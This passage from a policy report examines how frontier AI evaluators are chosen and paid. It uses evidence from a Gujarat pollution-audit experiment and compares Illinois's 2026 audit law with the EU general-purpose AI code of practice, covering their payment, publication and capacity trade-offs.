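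In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average payment stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were under the two systems.

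| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors reported as just within the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks found just within the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut the overall rate of false compliance reports by about 80%. It did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported far too many suspended particulate matter readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

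About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system widen this gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70% of the time when its reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit. More honest audits of AI developers might similarly change little unless a bad result has serious consequences.

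### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement, or whether central payment would have worked if plants had still chosen their auditors. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it, and re-checks might achieve little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

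The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old one. The timing suggests that the pay had an effect, but the researchers didn't assign it randomly, so another change at the start of the year could explain the rise.

The re-checks may have worked even without the other reforms. Under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors, an audit firm reported more accurately after a surprise re-check at one of the plants it audited. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it is right, a regulator could improve AI evaluations by re-checking some of them, without first settling who should pay.

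Some audit firms in the experiment worked in both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. So the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors. Much of the problem was moral hazard rather than adverse selection among auditors. That is encouraging for AI, where a regulator would have few other evaluators to turn to.

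### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Re-checking is harder in AI because a second team can't easily repeat a staff interview or a judgement about a company's safety culture. It can rerun an automated test on a saved copy of a model, much as it can measure the same chimney ten days later.

Paying for accuracy could backfire. If a skilled evaluator finds a dangerous capability that the re-checkers miss, a formula like Gujarat's would cut the evaluator's pay because the two results disagree. A better formula would penalise evaluators only for missing dangerous capabilities that the re-checkers could demonstrate.

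Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms were working at the sample plants in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than there were places. In frontier AI, only two or three organisations may be qualified to test for a particular danger, so a developer would have a good idea of which one it would get even if the evaluator were chosen at random.

### Other ways to choose and pay

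Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to auditee pays but don't recommend one, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

Insurers could pay for evaluations, and they want accurate ones because they lose money when they underestimate risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion. An evaluation that reduced the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand would save society $100 million on average but save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would spend far too little on preventing the worst outcomes. Insurers might also refuse to cover AI risks at all, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude those risks.

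An industry levy could fund many evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each, to a fund that would choose and pay evaluators. If each employee cost $1 million a year, an assessment the size of METR's autumn work at Anthropic would cost about $530,000, so even a $10 million contribution would pay for about 19.

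The main danger is that developers could capture the fund. An evaluator that offends one developer can now look for work with another, but if it offended the fund, it might have no other customers. A few large contributors could then soften every evaluation by influencing a single organisation. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from civil society and a protected way for evaluators to report interference. Those safeguards would help, but if contributions were voluntary, a large developer could still threaten to withdraw its money.

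A regulator could remove that threat by charging compulsory fees and assigning evaluators itself. However, random assignment could waste specialist knowledge. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks, so swapping their assignments would make both evaluations worse. The regulator could draw at random from the specialists in each subject, but that wouldn't help if a subject has only one specialist.

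Evaluators also need time to learn how a particular developer works. Suppose an evaluation lasts eleven weeks a year, and a new team spends the first six weeks learning the developer's systems. If the regulator assigns a new team every year, teams spend 45% of their time testing. If each team stays for three years, the figure rises to 82%. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, but these also give the evaluator and the developer more time to become close. The regulator may also come under pressure to protect a developer that its government relies on.

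Standard contracts would be easier to introduce. They could fix the time, access and publication rights in advance, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with better terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. But a developer that disliked a report could still hire someone else the following year.

Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work. The government would approve the non-profit's standards. The strongest objection to relying on accreditation alone comes from Gujarat, where auditors already had certificates to lose and still falsified many of their readings. An accrediting body would probably have to re-check evaluations itself. If it demanded a long track record, it could also keep out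 new evaluators when the field badly needs them.

### What Illinois requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

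Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. The audit provisions don't include a requirement like Gujarat's to change auditors periodically, and they don't stop a developer from dropping an auditor after a critical report.

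Individual auditors may also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for AI companies may still own shares that they can't yet sell. The act requires auditors to disclose their staff's conflicts in the report, so readers should learn about some of them.

Auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read it on site, take no notes and keep it confidential. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It may also redact the copies it sends to the state.

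The duty to publish should make it hard for a developer to commission three official audits and release only the best, but the developer can still ask several firms about their methods first and hire the one that seems most lenient.

The audit also checks only whether the developer has followed the act's requirements, including its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. It doesn't directly assess whether the models are safe. A developer with vague or lenient rules will pass more easily than one that makes demanding promises, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

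### What the EU code requires

The EU code focuses more on testing the models themselves. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

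Before releasing such a model, a signatory must normally get qualified outside evaluators to test it for severe risks. The evaluators can't be financially dependent on the developer or controlled by it, but the developer still appoints them. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, much longer than the few days evaluators have often had.

There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and fails to appoint any who are qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the EU's AI Office why it qualified for the exception.

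*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued for a similar exception while the code was still a draft, because there were so few evaluators. The exception is a reasonable response to the shortage, but it could also reward a developer for offering a low fee or harsh confidentiality terms. If nobody qualified applies, the developer may be able to proceed without an evaluation. The AI Office could discourage this by comparing the terms of failed searches with those of successful ones.

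The standard for a "qualified" evaluator is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require of evaluators.

After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer selects these evaluators too, but it must publish its criteria. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. This protects against selective reporting better than a rule about fees, because the developer can't suppress the less favourable reports.

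### What happens when audits become compulsory?

When evaluation is voluntary, a developer can stay silent and leave outsiders unsure whether it has anything to hide. A compulsory audit removes that option if the authorities enforce it. In Gujarat, a plant could be shut down for failing to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted nothing in a typical year. Some had closed or said the rule didn't apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the old system were avoiding the audits.

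Illinois has much weaker penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. A developer expecting a terrible audit might prefer to pay the fine, though openly breaking the law would also damage its reputation.

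Compulsory audits could also spread a small number of evaluators too thinly. Suppose evaluators can together supply 60 months of work a year, every developer has one serious hidden flaw, and the chance of finding it after *t* months of testing is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). The table compares a voluntary system, in which three developers get 20 months of work each, with a compulsory system, in which twelve developers get five months each.

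| | Three volunteers | Twelve compulsory audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each flaw | 86% | 39% |
| Flaws found on average | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Flaws found if the first four months of each audit go on learning the developer's systems | 2.4 | 1.1 |

If testing can start immediately, the shallow, compulsory audits find more flaws in total than the voluntary ones, because the first few months of testing are the most productive. But each clean report means much less, since 61% of the flaws go unnoticed. If evaluators need four months to learn each developer's systems, the compulsory audits find fewer than half as many flaws as the voluntary ones. Common record formats and reusable tests would let evaluators start testing sooner, which would make a compulsory system much more useful.

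The number of evaluators won't stay fixed. Soder and Oueslati argue that a firm requirement would give new organisations the confidence to enter the market, eventually lowering prices and expanding capacity. Illinois has left about a year and a half between signing the law and requiring the first audits, which gives firms some time to hire and train people.

But demand for audits isn't necessarily demand for good ones. A commenter quoted in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, warned that "market incentives likely tilt towards incentivizing lax audits". Brundage and colleagues likewise worry that requiring audits could encourage auditors to churn out poor work. A developer that needs only a signed report has little reason to pay for a thorough investigation, which can lead to low audit prices like those in Gujarat.

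Illinois requires auditors to be competent, name the staff involved and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. It doesn't require them to report how long they spent or how much they were paid. Publishing those two figures would reveal few trade secrets and would help readers spot audits that were too cheap or too quick to have found much.
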